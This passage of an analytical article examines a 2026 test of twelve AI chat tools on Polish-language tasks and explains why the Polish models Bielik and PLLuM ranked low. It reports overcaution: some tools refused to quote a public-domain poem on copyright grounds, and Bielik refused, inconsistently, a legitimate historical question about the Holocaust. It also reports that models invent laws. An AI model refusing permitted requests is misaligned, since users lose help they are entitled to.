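Luck affects both tools' averages, so the gap between them varies more than either average does. Its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 0.47. Bielik's lead over PLLuM is slightly smaller than that, so a second run could easily reverse it. GPT-5.2 leads Bielik by 1.28, or 2.7 standard deviations, and luck of this kind would very rarely produce such a gap between two equally good tools. If the marks varied by 2 instead of 1.5, GPT-5.2's lead would still be about two standard deviations.

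This calculation covers only chance variation in the answers. It does not account for any preferences the eleven raters shared or for the choice of the twenty tasks.

### Points instead of averages

In his ranking by points, Jeleśniański gave a tool two points for each task on which it averaged above 8.5 and one for each on which it averaged from 7 to 8.5. A tool could earn at most 40 points, 20 of them for work tasks. The last column below is the difference between the two totals he published.

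| Place by average | Tool | Points, all tasks | Points, work tasks | Points, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | Qwen | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | Meta AI (Llama) | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | ChatGPT | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | Grok | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | Claude | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | Le Chat (Mistral) | 11 | 6 | 5 |
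| 10 | Bielik | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 | PLLuM | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | Hugging Face chat (EuroLLM) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Points limit the damage from a complete failure, because an answer that averages 1 earns zero, the same as one that averages 6.9. If a couple of failures had dragged down an otherwise strong Bielik, it should do much better in this table than in the first one, but it moves up only to a tie with Mistral. Even with the full two points on both of its failed tasks, Bielik would have had 15, three fewer than Grok, the lowest of the seven leading tools.

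The points have their own weakness because tiny differences around 7 and 8.5 become whole points. A tool that averaged exactly 7.0 on every task would get 20 points, while one that averaged 6.9 on every task would get none. A tool that averaged 8.6 on ten tasks and 6.9 on the other ten would also get 20 points, although its overall average would be 7.75.

Some tasks also have almost no effect on the points comparison. No tool reached 7 on either humour task, so none earned points for them. Gemini did best on both, which raised its average but not its points, and this may partly explain why Qwen caught up with it. Grok also earned nothing for the second-best joke. Only Llama earned a point for correcting a difficult Polish text, while every tool earned at least one for the riddle about an entrepreneur.

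Both scorings put the same seven tools ahead of the same five. On points, there is a clear gap between the groups, from Grok's 18 to DeepSeek's 13. All four European models are in the lower group in both scorings, with EuroLLM last. Gemini has the highest average and ties for first on points. Bielik has a small lead over PLLuM in both tables, but the two scorings use the same answers and marks, so their agreement adds little support for that lead.

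The order within the upper group is less stable. Claude, sixth by average, has as many points as Llama and more than ChatGPT. Grok drops from fifth to seventh. Mistral also loses its narrow lead over Bielik.

The order of the answers in the raters' files may have affected the places of Qwen and Llama more than those of the other tools. This makes the top of the table less certain but hardly affects the Polish models. Without Qwen and Llama, Bielik would have come eighth of ten and PLLuM ninth.

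### Work tasks and the rest

Half of the twenty tasks concerned professional work: Polish companies, emails, management, law and marketing. The other half covered culture, language, facts about Poland, deduction and humour. Jeleśniański concludes in his summary that the models handled the work tasks better, and the category averages are consistent with this, at about 7.4 for work and 6.6 for the rest.

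Most of the gap between work and non-work categories comes from humour, which averaged 4.4, more than two points below any other category. Without humour, the non-work categories average about 7.2 and the gap shrinks by roughly three quarters. The tools did best on deduction (8.4), which is not a work category, and law came second with 8.2. Jeleśniański suspects that his legal tasks were too easy. Nine of the twelve tools earned the full two points on the VAT question, so it did little to separate the good tools from the very good ones.

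According to Jeleśniański, ranking the tools by their averages on work tasks alone changes little, except that Claude rises into the top three. Ranking them on those tasks by points instead puts Microsoft 365 Copilot first, because it was fairly good at almost everything. It had not been in the top three on any task until the fifteenth, which asked for advice for a future entrepreneur.

Bielik has six points for work, as many as Mistral and one more than DeepSeek. That one-point lead is weak grounds for a company to choose Bielik over DeepSeek, because a rise in a single task average from 6.9 to 7.0 would be enough to produce it. Points on ten tasks can differ even between two tools with the same model. Copilot scores higher than ChatGPT on the work tasks but four points lower on the others. Microsoft may have set up Copilot for office work, though the cut-offs at 7 and 8.5 probably also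 contribute to the difference.

DeepSeek is in the lower group because of its work answers. On the non-work tasks it earned eight points, the same as Grok and one more than Copilot. The European models scored low on both kinds of task. None earned more than six points for work or five for the rest, while each of the leading seven earned at least ten for work and seven for the rest.

### Twenty other tasks

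The overall average gives a joke the same weight as a question about VAT. Few users would weight them equally, and Jeleśniański encourages readers to build their own ranking from the results. Someone who mostly wants help with emails would look at Gemini, Grok and Claude, which the raters liked best for that, despite Grok's modest point total. He also warns against sweeping conclusions, such as that the free Qwen's strong result justifies cancelling every paid subscription.

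Kondracki, of the Bielik project, told XYZ about a "ragged technological frontier", meaning that a model may do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder. For example, he said Bielik can write an essay in the style of a well-known author, but neither it nor ChatGPT can write decent lyrics for disco polo, a simple and very popular kind of Polish dance music. If ability is that uneven, a different set of twenty tasks could have given any of the tools a noticeably different average.

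It is hard to say how different the ranking would be with other tasks, but the existing results offer some guidance. Bielik trails GPT-5.2 by an average of 1.28 marks per task. Suppose a new test kept ten of the old tasks, on which the average gap was also 1.28, and replaced the other ten. To draw level, Bielik would have to beat GPT-5.2 by an average of 1.28 marks on the new tasks. Tasks chosen to suit Bielik might produce that lead, but a broad mixture of everyday requests probably would not, given that Bielik earned fewer points than ChatGPT in both halves of this test. PLLuM could catch up with Bielik more easily, because it would need an average lead of only 0.43 marks on the new tasks, which one or two lucky choices of task could supply.

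Kondracki does not expect Bielik to win a general contest either. He told XYZ that there was "no chance we'll always outperform a closed model, even in Polish". A much larger test has since produced a similar result. *Benchmark PUMA* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes 900 tasks on Polish history, culture and daily life, on which the leading models did fairly well and the Polish ones, which could take part only in some categories, did poorly.

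## Where the Polish models lost points and where they held up

Jeleśniański wrote two tasks for each of ten categories. The last column below shows how many tools averaged at least 7 on each task, in the order listed. He described such an average as "fairly good".

| Category | The two tasks | Category average | Tools at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Work out a train's route; riddle about an entrepreneur | 8.4 | 10 and 12 |
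| Law and tax | VAT rates; consumer law | 8.2 | 9 and 11 |
| Companies | Five IT companies; the most innovative companies | 7.4 | 10 and 9 |
| Email | Staff training; selling solar panels | 7.3 | 8 and 10 |
| Facts about Poland | Current facts; German camps and the Holocaust | 7.1 | 5 and 11 |
| Marketing | Presentation on *obwarzanki*; railway advert | 7.1 | 8 and 8 |
| Management | Advice before starting a business; an employee who misses deadlines | 6.8 | 3 and 7 |
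| Culture | Quotation from *Pan Tadeusz*; Christmas customs | 6.6 | 7 and 10 |
| Language | Correcting a text; choosing the right word | 6.6 | 1 and 10 |
| Humour | A joke; a funny radio script | 4.4 | 0 and 0 |

A category average can combine two very different results. Ten tools did well at choosing the right word, for example, but only one at correcting a text. Jeleśniański published most single-task averages as charts. Together, his table of points, each tool's total and his comments show how Bielik and PLLuM did on most tasks.

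### The first twelve lines of *Pan Tadeusz*

Jeleśniański asked for the first twelve lines of *Pan Tadeusz*, Adam Mickiewicz's 1834 poem, whose opening generations of Poles have learned by heart. A good answer had to reproduce the lines exactly, and he already knew from his pilots that this was difficult for models. He had also noticed that some models refused on copyright grounds, although the copyright expired long ago.

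Seven tools managed to quote the poem. The other five, including both Polish models, came after what he calls "a very long gap" and failed completely. He does not say which of the five misquoted the poem and which refused to quote it.

Kondracki told XYZ that "quoting is not the role of the model" and that connecting Bielik to a national library would be far more efficient. He also said that tests of book quotations mostly reveal what a model's developers trained it on, and whether they used unlicensed material. That objection has little force here because anyone may copy Mickiewicz, though it can be fair when the book is a recent novel. Bielik's training data included Wikipedia and the European cultural collection Europeana, according to Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) in *Bielik 11B v3*, the model's technical report, so permission was probably not the obstacle.

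Kondracki is more convincing when he denies that the failure makes Bielik worse at Polish. The task tests exact recall of one text, and someone can write excellent Polish without knowing the poem by heart. That makes it one of the least informative of the twenty tasks about how well a model writes. Still, a Polish user could reasonably ask for the poem, and the foreign tools may have had help from web search.

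### Correcting a text and choosing a word

The text correction result is harder for the Polish teams to dismiss. Jeleśniański gave the tools a difficult Polish text full of errors. They had to understand the text as well as fix its spelling, and notice, for instance, that Jan and Janusz are two different names. They could not find the answer with a search engine. Llama did best, ahead of the commercial models. EuroLLM finished around the middle, ahead of Bielik and PLLuM.

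Kondracki says that Bielik is "fantastic" for working with Polish text and comparable to a large model such as ChatGPT. But in correcting a Polish text, Bielik lost to EuroLLM, the weakest tool in the test overall. This is only weak evidence against Kondracki's claim, because the raters disagreed widely about the corrections and the task used only one text.

The other language task had nearly the opposite result. The tools had to pick the correct word in each of three pairs and justify the choice. Most had little trouble with the first two pairs. The last pair was "pomoże" and "pomorze".

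The Polish word "pomoże" ("will help") sounds exactly like "Pomorze", the Polish name for Pomerania, a region on the Baltic coast, because "ż" and "rz" sound the same. Polish place names take a capital letter, as in English, so "pomorze" with a small p was a deliberate mistake and only "pomoże" was correct. An English equivalent might pair "whales" with "wales". Some tools marked both words as correct, evidently because they matched "pomorze" to the region without accounting for the small letter.

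Jeleśniański thinks that the general meaning of a word sometimes overrides its exact spelling in a model's processing. He rejects a technical explanation based on how models read text. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than reading letter by letter, and this could in principle hide a capital letter. But Qwen treats "Apple" and "apple" as different tokens, so it had the information it needed and still got the pair wrong.

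EuroLLM had by far the weakest result here. Bielik appears to have been one of only four tools to earn the full two points, ahead of Gemini, Qwen and Llama. PLLuM apparently earned none. This task could support the claim that Bielik knows Polish spelling better than the big models, but the text correction could support the opposite, and two tasks are too few to decide which is right.

### The Holocaust refusal

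Jeleśniański tested what the tools would call the concentration camps in occupied Poland. Nazi Germany built and ran them, and the phrase "Polish camps", which foreign media have sometimes used, causes great offence in Poland because it suggests that Poles were responsible. Eleven tools, including PLLuM and EuroLLM, did fairly well or better, and he found that they conveyed the historical truth "quite well".

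Bielik was the exception and refused in English. When Jeleśniański repeated the prompt, it answered about half the time. He concludes from this that the topic is not off limits for Bielik and that its behaviour is unstable, which he thinks should be easy to fix.

The way developers train a model to refuse helps explain the instability. After Bielik had learned from a large body of text, its developers trained it on 20 million instructions and dialogues, then on more than 114,000 examples that paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, as Ociepa and colleagues describe. Training on such pairs makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, so if some of those answers are refusals, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Because it learns this tendency rather than a list of forbidden topics, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one can end up near the boundary between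 answering and refusing.

At the boundary, chance decides. Suppose a model can begin its answer in only two ways, with a refusal that has the score *r* or with a real answer that has the score *a*. The probability that it refuses is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *a*)/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. If the two scores are equal, the model refuses half the time at any temperature above zero. If the refusal is ahead by 0.5, the model refuses 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92% of the time at 0.2. A lower temperature would therefore make Bielik more consistent, but it might consistently refuse.

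Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of inconsistency in four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, about Bielik's size. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests led to different decisions on different attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1. Prompts with several sentences tended to produce less stable decisions, and Jeleśniański's prompt contained four questions.

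Larsen scores stability as the share of attempts that end in the most common decision, and calls a prompt unstable if the score is below 0.8. Bielik's score on the Holocaust question would be around 0.5. But Larsen did not test Bielik, and used requests that a model should refuse, while Jeleśniański's question was one it should answer. The comparison makes it plausible that Bielik's trouble is a common weakness of small models. It cannot show whether Bielik refuses legitimate questions more often than its rivals.

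Copyright requests were the least stable in Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, and 89% of them scored below 0.8 for stability. So a tool that declined to quote *Pan Tadeusz* on copyright grounds might have quoted it on the next attempt.

It is less clear why Bielik refused in English. About a fifth of the documents in its main training data were in English, against 54% in Polish, and its developers built it on a French model not optimised for Polish. They also used other models, including DeepSeek, to generate some of the answers in the preference pairs. Bielik could have learned to refuse in English at any of these stages. A separate safety filter on the public web page could also have produced the refusal, although a filter that checked only the prompt would normally give the same result every time.

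Bielik answered correctly in the repeat tests whenever it answered at all, so its low mark for refusing is not evidence that it lacked the historical information. The raters were still right to mark refusals low, because a pupil who asks about the camps and gets an apology in English learns nothing about them. Jeleśniański's repeat tests covered only version 3.0. Version 3.1, its successor, is the same size, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland’s Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026), but with its reasoning mode it may respond to the question differently.

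### Facts, companies and the law

The other task on facts asked for the most current information possible about Poland and for the funniest and the wisest Pole. Only five tools reached 7, and Qwen stood out. Neither Polish model was among the five, though Bielik did noticeably better than PLLuM. A model built in Poland has no obvious advantage with recent facts, since every model's training data stop at some date. Wilkowski concluded from the much larger PUMA test that adapting a model to the Polish cultural context is not enough on its own.

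Both Polish models did better on the two deduction tasks. In one, the tools had to work out from clues where a train was coming from and where it was going. In the other, they were given a description of an entrepreneur and had to say when the person had started the business, who was president at the time and which event in Polish history might be connected with the story. Bielik and PLLuM earned one point for each task, while the seven leading tools earned two. On the train task, the Polish models beat their European rivals, Mistral and EuroLLM, which did worst.

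PLLuM's best result on a work task came when Jeleśniański asked for five Polish IT companies with their founders and founding dates, in chronological order. Most tools chose from the same few names, such as Comarch, Asseco, LiveChat and the games company CD Projekt. Only PLLuM listed G2A and Silentium, and it averaged above 8.5 even though it gave false details for Silentium. The answers could be checked, but the raters either missed the error or did not mind it much, so the score probably overstates PLLuM's performance.

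PLLuM then "clearly failed" the next task, in Jeleśniański's words. The tools had to give criteria for the most innovative Polish company, name three companies that met them, justify each choice, and label every statement in the justification as fact or opinion. The other results were fairly even. Jeleśniański does not explain what PLLuM got wrong, but it may have struggled to keep track of several instructions at once and make an argument. The list of IT companies required a model to recall facts and sort them by date.

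The two Polish models had their best shared result on the VAT question, which described two situations and asked which rates applied. Both were among the nine tools that earned the full two points.

In the 2024 pilot, Bielik 2.3 was one of only three of the nine tools to answer the same question correctly. Bielik did not get worse at this task between 2024 and 2026, but most of its competitors caught up, so a correct answer no longer set it apart. One question is weak evidence of a trend, but the result fits what a small project should expect, since its rivals can improve quickly even where it started ahead.

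The consumer law question produced more even results. Each Polish model earned one point, and only EuroLLM earned none. Jeleśniański suspects that the many online terms and conditions and forum discussions in the training data made the question easier. The high average for law is not a reason to rely on these tools for legal advice, because neither question required precise references to legislation. Jakub Ferek, an IT lawyer and trainer at Oxido, warns in Jeleśniański's summary that models, especially open ones, often invent laws and court rulings, and he recommends treating them as an untrained legal assistant.

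### Customs, emails, advice and adverts

For the task on Polish Christmas customs, ten tools averaged between 7 and 8.5, apparently including both Polish ones, and none scored higher. Jeleśniański explains that no tool mentioned, without being asked, that customs vary across Poland. Bielik didn't either, although its developers had set out to capture regional differences and had included the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia in its training data.

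One of the two emails had to tell staff about AI training and tactfully warn them that they might lose a bonus if they did not complete it. The other had to sell solar panels to a furniture manufacturer. The raters liked the emails by Gemini, Grok and Claude best. Ten of the twelve tools reached 7 for the sales email, and PLLuM was one of the two that did not. It earned no points for the staff email either.

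The management tasks were harder for all the models. Only Claude, Qwen and Copilot reached 7 for their advice to a future entrepreneur. In the other task, a manager asked about an employee who was repeatedly late with work and was holding up the team. Qwen, Llama, Gemini, Claude and Mistral gave the best answers, with very similar marks. Mistral's result shows that a European model could keep up with the leaders on this kind of task.

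The marketing task about *obwarzanki* tested local knowledge as well as writing. The tools had to distinguish these Kraków bagels from pretzels, which they did well, and propose an advertising campaign, places to sell them, a budget and a slogan. Qwen did best. EuroLLM reached 7, but neither Polish model did. The last task was to write an advert for business travel on the fast trains of PKP Intercity, the national long-distance operator. The raters preferred the versions by Claude, Qwen, Gemini and Grok. Jeleśniański liked some of the proposals but found the models' creativity derivative.

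### The jokes

Jeleśniański asked for a joke that would make every Pole laugh. Gemini did best, followed by Grok and Claude, and every other tool averaged below 5. He writes that none of the jokes particularly amused him or matched even an average comedy sketch. Quite a few relied on harmful stereotypes of Poles, including one by Llama that the raters disagreed about enormously. The tools did little better at writing a humorous radio script describing the morning commute in Poland, and Gemini won again.

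In his summary, Jeleśniański suggests that humour may be the ultimate test of whether AI matches human ability. The results show that these tools were not funny on the day, but not how far behind people they were, because no person wrote a joke for the raters to mark. "Every Pole" is also an impossible audience, and a professional comedian given the same instruction might not have scored 7 either. Mixing a few unlabelled jokes by human writers into the raters' files would have provided a comparison with little extra work.

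The humour tasks also do little to distinguish the Polish models from the others. Training heavily on Polish text evidently did not make Bielik or PLLuM funny, but the much larger models, trained on far more text of every kind, were not funny either.

### Right answers and matters of taste

Raters could mostly check the answers to ten of the twenty tasks: the quotation, the list of IT companies, and the two tasks each on language, facts, deduction and law. The other ten depended mainly on judgement. The division is rough, because the first group includes a question about who the wisest Pole is, which has no checkable answer, and the second includes an account of Christmas customs, which can contain factual mistakes.

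The two Polish models scored about the same on checkable tasks, but Bielik scored higher on matters of taste. PLLuM earned eight of its nine points on checkable tasks and one, for Christmas customs, on matters of taste. Bielik earned seven or eight of its 11 points on checkable tasks and the rest on matters of taste. The seven leading tools each earned roughly 13 to 16 points on checkable tasks and 5 to 8 on matters of taste. These figures could be off by a point for some tools, because the totals Jeleśniański published for all tasks add up to one less than the marks in his table.

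Bielik earned about half as many points as the leaders on both kinds of task. PLLuM did about as well as Bielik on tasks with a right answer, but fell much further behind when it had to write an email, give advice or sell something.

The points do not show the size of the gap. A tool that averaged 6.9 on every email and advert would get no points for them, and PLLuM's marks are consistent with several such near misses. Its overall average of 5.95 corresponds to 119 marks over twenty tasks. At least 52 of these came from the seven tasks on which it earned points, leaving at most 67 for the other thirteen, or about 5.2 each. If it did very badly on *Pan Tadeusz* and the jokes, its emails could still have averaged close to 7.

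PLLuM trailed the leaders most on tasks where there was little to look up, which matters for the dispute about web access. A search function would probably have fixed its *Pan Tadeusz* answer and helped with current facts, but it would not have made its sales email more persuasive.

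## Why the Polish models scored lower

Both Polish teams took open-weight models that other companies had released and trained them further, mostly on Polish text, a process called continued pretraining. This costs far less than training a new model, because the starting model can already form sentences and has learned a good deal about the world. The PLLuM family was built on models from Meta and Mistral, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*. Bielik and the PLLuM version that Jeleśniański tested both derive from Mistral models.

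### How Bielik reached 11 billion parameters

A language model processes text in layers, each of which adjusts the result of the one before. Mistral 7B v0.2, Bielik's starting model, has 32 layers. The Bielik team copied the whole stack, placed the copy on top of the original, and removed some layers where the two met. This method is known as depth up-scaling. With seven layers removed from each stack, the total is

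2 × (32 − 7) = 50.

Ociepa and colleagues mention eight layers, but the total comes to 50 only with seven. By the dimensions they list, each layer has about 218 million parameters, so the 18 extra layers add about 3.9 billion and take the model from 7.2 to 11.2 billion.

Copying layers adds no knowledge, since the duplicates contain the same numbers, but it gives the model more capacity, which further training can fill. Version 2 trained on 198 billion tokens, and version 3.0 on 1.1 trillion in 32 languages. Bielik is small partly because its developers stopped at 50 layers so that it would still run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

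The extra training in Polish worked, despite the low place in the Oxido test. On the Polish questions in INCLUDE, a collection of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 37%, while Bielik v3 scored 64% even before its developers had trained it to follow instructions.

Bielik also kept Mistral's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and Mistral had not designed it for Polish. It splits the preamble to the Polish constitution into 747 tokens, but the English translation into 408. The extra tokens make Bielik slower in Polish and limit how much Polish text it can take in at once. They could also make the language harder for the model to learn, but there is little sign of that. Qwen3's tokenizer needs 625 tokens for the same preamble, and a later Qwen model came second in the Oxido test. The Bielik project also tried a tokenizer made for Polish. According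 to *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), the version of Bielik with that tokenizer scored 64.1 on a set of Polish language tasks, slightly below the original's 65.9.

### PLLuM and its eight experts

PLLuM 8x7B uses the same design as Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every token passes through one large block of parameters in each layer. Mixtral has eight such blocks per layer, called experts, and a small router that picks two of them for each token. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because the router learns during training which experts to use, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or poetry.

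The "8x7B" suggests 56 billion parameters, but the experts share the rest of the model. One expert from every layer adds up to about 5.64 billion parameters, and the shared parts to about 1.6 billion. The model therefore stores

8 × 5.64 + 1.6 ≈ 46.7 billion parameters,

but for any one token it uses only

2 × 5.64 + 1.6 ≈ 12.9 billion.

PLLuM 8x7B has four times as many parameters as Bielik, so it needs much more memory, but it does only slightly more calculation per token. It finished just below Bielik in the test.

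PLLuM likely scored lower than Bielik partly because it learned from less Polish text. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish training corpus of 140 billion tokens. Bielik 3.0 trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and slightly more than half of the documents were in Polish. The two teams may count tokens differently, but Bielik probably had several times as much Polish text.

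The starting model may matter too. Ociepa and colleagues list several PLLuM models' scores on the Polish EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges people's emotions. PLLuM 8x7B scored 45, while PLLuM 12B scored 52 with about a quarter of the parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version, which started from Llama, scored 73. The public chatbot may use different versions, but these scores suggest that the same team can get very different results from different starting models.

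A newer PLLuM variant starts from Granite 4.0, a family of open-weight models from the American company IBM. This addresses one possible cause of the low scores, the choice of starting model, but does not by itself give PLLuM more Polish text or better examples of how to answer.

### Size and stored facts

Marek Magryś, the director of Cyfronet, told Rotkiewicz that parameters encode the rules of a language, information about the world and the connections between ideas. He said commercial models have trillions of parameters, compared with about 11 billion in the largest Bielik and 70 billion in the largest PLLuM. If models store facts in their parameters, smaller models should contain fewer facts.

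Larger models scored higher on questions from the Polish specialist examinations for doctors, for which Ociepa and colleagues give results for several sizes of the same model. Llama 3.1 scored 41% with 8 billion parameters, 62% with 70 billion and 69% with 405 billion. Qwen2.5 rose from 43% with 7 billion to 50% with 14 billion and 64% with 72 billion. Models in one family usually share much of their training data, so size is the most likely reason for the difference. Despite its Polish training, Bielik 3.0 scored 50%, about the same as the Qwen model nearest to it in size and well below models six times as large.

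The twelve lines of *Pan Tadeusz* are a more extreme test of memory, because a paraphrase is no use. They contain 84 words. If a model gets each word right with probability *p*, and one mistake does not affect the next, its chance of quoting the whole passage correctly is

*p*^84.

A model that gets each word right 99.9% of the time recites the whole poem correctly in 92% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 43%, and at 95% in about 1%. One wrong word often leads to more, so the drop may be steeper. Small differences in memory can therefore separate models that can recite the poem from those that can't, which is roughly the pattern Jeleśniański found.

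Kondracki told XYZ that Bielik and PLLuM failed because they are not databases and do not have the poem encoded. No language model is a database, but a large one can often reproduce a text that appeared many times in its training data. Both Polish teams also removed duplicates from their training text, which is good practice but removes some of the repetition that helps a model memorize a passage. Developers elsewhere do this too, so it probably explains little of the gap. Web search is a more serious complication because it may have helped the foreign tools.

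Size explains the rest of the ranking much less well. EuroLLM came last, although the version listed in *LLM ranking report 2026 on content generation in the Polish language* (Jeleśniański, 2026) has 22 billion parameters, twice as many as Bielik. PLLuM, with 46.7 billion, also finished below Bielik. DeepSeek's V3 models have about 685 billion and Llama 4 at most about 400 billion, yet Llama came third and DeepSeek eighth. Small size probably hurt the Polish models, but a large model can still do poorly if its training or the product around it is weak.

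Bielik's developers are working on a model with more than 100 billion parameters, according to eGospodarka.pl. Of their plans, this one most directly addresses the shortage of stored knowledge. Version 3.1 addresses it only partly. It was trained on another 500 billion tokens and gained 5 percentage points on INCLUDE, but it still has 11 billion parameters, which now cover 56 languages instead of 32.

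### Practice at open-ended writing

A model learns to write a tactful email on request mostly after pretraining, when developers train it on instructions and preferred answers. Weak training at this stage could explain why PLLuM did about as well as Bielik on questions with a right answer but much worse on matters of taste.

PLLuM's developers prepared 77,000 instructions of their own and 100,000 preference examples, while Bielik's team used 20 million instructions and dialogues. These totals alone are weak evidence of how well either model learned to write. Bielik's team had models generate many of its examples from existing documents, and a model may learn more from one careful example written by a person than from many generated ones.

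When Bielik's team expanded its preference data for version 3.0, it added more logic and mathematics, along with exercises in using tools and longer conversations. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. Bielik trained on 143,000 problems whose answers a program could check. The program rewarded the correct result of a calculation, the right option in a multiple-choice question or the right request to an outside tool.

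No such program can check whether a joke is funny or whether an email will offend the staff, so the last stage gave Bielik no direct practice at the ten Oxido tasks that depended mainly on judgement. Between versions 2.6 and 3.0, Bielik's score on the Polish EQ-Bench fell slightly, from 73.8 to 71.2, while its knowledge and translation scores rose. The drop is consistent with the choice of training material, but it is too small to prove that the focus on mathematics weakened the model's social skills.

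Jeleśniański similarly notes that the big laboratories compete over Olympiad problems and doctoral-level reasoning, and he wonders whether ordinary users just need a model that can write a difficult email well. He thinks the strong results of Qwen and Llama may reflect a different emphasis.

This explanation is plausible, but it is harder to confirm than the one about size. Ociepa and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 million instructions asked for emails, adverts or advice, and the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish comparable figures. The best test would be to give Bielik extra training on good Polish emails and adverts, change nothing else, and have people mark answers from both versions without knowing which wrote them. If the marks rose a lot, size could not be the main obstacle to better writing. Version 3.1 mainly changes the model's languages, reasoning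 and tool use, so it does little to address this possible cause.

### Reasoning

Bielik 3.0 had no separate reasoning step, and its developers knew that reasoning was a weakness. *Making Bielik LLM Reason (Better)* (Trybus, Bartnicki and Kinas, 2026) appeared on 12 March, three days after the Oxido report. Two of its three authors work on the Bielik project.

They wrote Polish questions in 18 categories, including formal logic, probability and judging arguments. One puzzle, for example, rules out one place in a queue for each of three people and asks which orders remain possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked each final answer as wrong, partly right or right. These are some of the results:

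| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Not published | 87% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 14B | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 68% |
| Bielik-R | 11B | 56% |
| Bielik v3 | 11B | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 44% |

Size is not the main problem. Qwen3 8B, which can reason before answering, is smaller than Bielik but scored 23 points higher. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored about the same as Bielik, while its reasoning version, which is the same size, scored 24 points higher. Bielik-R, an unreleased experimental reasoning model that the team built from Bielik 2.6, scored 11 points higher than that version.

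Trybus and colleagues report that Bielik 2.3 could handle some short puzzles with few conditions, but began to make things up and contradict itself when they added more. If they changed a puzzle halfway through, it had trouble dropping its earlier assumptions. They write that Bielik appears not to "know how to begin" many tasks. By contrast, Google's Gemma 3 12B tried to draw up a truth table for the propositional logic questions, as a student would, and did better on them than any other model. The researchers suspect that Bielik's trouble is due more to unfamiliarity with such procedures than to an inability to deduce. They plan to train it on the kinds of problem it fails.

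The Oxido test had only two deduction tasks, and Bielik averaged between 7 and 8.5 on each. Perfect tens on both would have raised its overall average by only 0.15 to 0.3, and it was 1.28 behind GPT-5.2. Reasoning may also help a model plan a presentation or check that it has followed every instruction, so the full effect could be larger, but extended thinking did little for GPT-5.2 in the play-off. The missing reasoning step was probably a minor cause of Bielik's low average, although it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted help with logic or mathematics.

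Version 3.1 addresses this cause with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. This mode may help with the train riddle but is much less likely to help with the joke.

### The product around the model

The same paper gives some support to Kondracki's description of Bielik as an engine. Trybus and colleagues describe Bielik-M, a system that uses Bielik 3 to solve mathematics problems from the Polish school-leaving exam. Several agents share the work. One chooses a method, another writes a short program to do the calculation, and a third explains the solution to the student. The system can also look up 53 mathematical methods and more than 200 past exam problems.

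The researchers conclude that even an 11-billion-parameter model can solve problems at this level with such support, though they give no score for the system. The software around Bielik makes up for its poor arithmetic and limited memory without changing the parameters it learned in training. These weaknesses show when the model is used as a chatbot without that software.

Bielik 3.1 should make such systems easier to build because it can call outside tools and return answers in a fixed format that other programs can read. Bielik's developers tested these abilities on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, eGospodarka.pl reports. They have also released an add-on that lets Bielik classify information and make simple decisions. Kondracki said it could recognise a question that needs current data and start a web search, according to Rzeczpospolita. That would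 address his complaint about web access.

It is too early to call the problem solved, however. Warsaw Business Journal calls version 3.1 experimental and reports that the team has only begun preparing its agent capabilities. A better product would also help most on questions that a document or a calculation can settle. Bielik-M's software, for example, can check a sum but would have no way to check an advert.

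### Money

Funding limits nearly everything else on this list, because it pays for larger models, better data and more people to write and rate examples. An expert commentary in XYZ estimates that training one of the largest leading models costs about 500 million dollars, or 2 billion złoty, and that the wider ecosystem around such models costs up to 2 billion dollars more. The training cost alone is nearly 140 times PLLuM's 2024 grant of about 14.5 million złoty.

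The comparison is rough. The commentary does not explain how its author arrived at 500 million dollars, and PLLuM's grant had to cover much more than one training run. Kocoń and colleagues describe 18 models, a new collection of text and a prototype assistant for public services. But the grant does not include all the resources behind PLLuM, because the project could also use a computing cluster with more than 300 NVIDIA H100 chips that two existing research institutions had set up in 2023.

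Bielik had no large budget, but its main training run can be estimated. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations. For Bielik 3.0, that is

6 × 11.2 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²².

If a suitable chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs 3 dollars an hour to rent, the run would take about 51,000 chip-hours and cost around 150,000 dollars. This leaves out failed attempts, later training, data preparation, people's time, and whatever Mistral spent on the model that Bielik started from. Even if the real cost was ten times higher, it would be a tiny fraction of the XYZ estimate for a leading model.

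Bielik scored slightly higher than PLLuM, even though PLLuM had a government grant and Bielik relied on volunteers and free computing time. The XYZ commentary argues that projects like Bielik can do better than state-supported ones, and that organising the spending well matters more than increasing it. One narrow lead in one test is weak evidence for such general claims. Magryś told Rotkiewicz that neither Poland nor Europe has the money for general models as large as the American and Chinese ones, and this claim is easier to accept.

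The next Bielik may face the same problem. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kondracki says public funding can take 11 months to arrive, which he considers too long in AI, and that Poland has too few suitable chips. The planned model is also meant to have its own architecture. If this means the team can no longer start from Mistral's parameters, the new model will have to learn from scratch much of what Bielik got from them.

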